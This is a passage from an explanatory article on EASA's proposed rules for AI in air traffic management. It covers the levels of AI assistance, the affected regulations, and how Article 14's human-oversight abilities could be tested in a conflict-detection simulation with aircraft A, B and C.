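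The proposal includes guidance on human factors and covers both AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. EASA lists the regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing among those affected. The intended uses include conflict detection and resolution, which EASA slides available from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) name as an example of AI in air traffic management.

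EASA has also issued broader guidance on AI, which adjusts its objectives to the level of risk and discusses the expected effect on air traffic management rules (EASA). Such guidance helps developers prepare an application, but it does not have the force of regulation.

Article 14 describes abilities but gives no test for them, so a provider or regulator would still have to decide what counts as sufficient. To test the ability to notice anomalies, a simulation could have the tool send B up to level 360. The criterion could require the controller to identify C as the problem by 5 minutes 43 seconds, the latest time that still allows a climb to level 370. A questionnaire asking whether the controller felt able to oversee the tool would be a much weaker interpretation of the same wording.

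AI regulations may also not cover some resolution tools. ARGOS searches for solutions with hand-written rules, and whether such a tool counts as AI depends on the legal definition and on how the developers built it. Either way, a controller monitoring it would need to know the same things about A, B and C.
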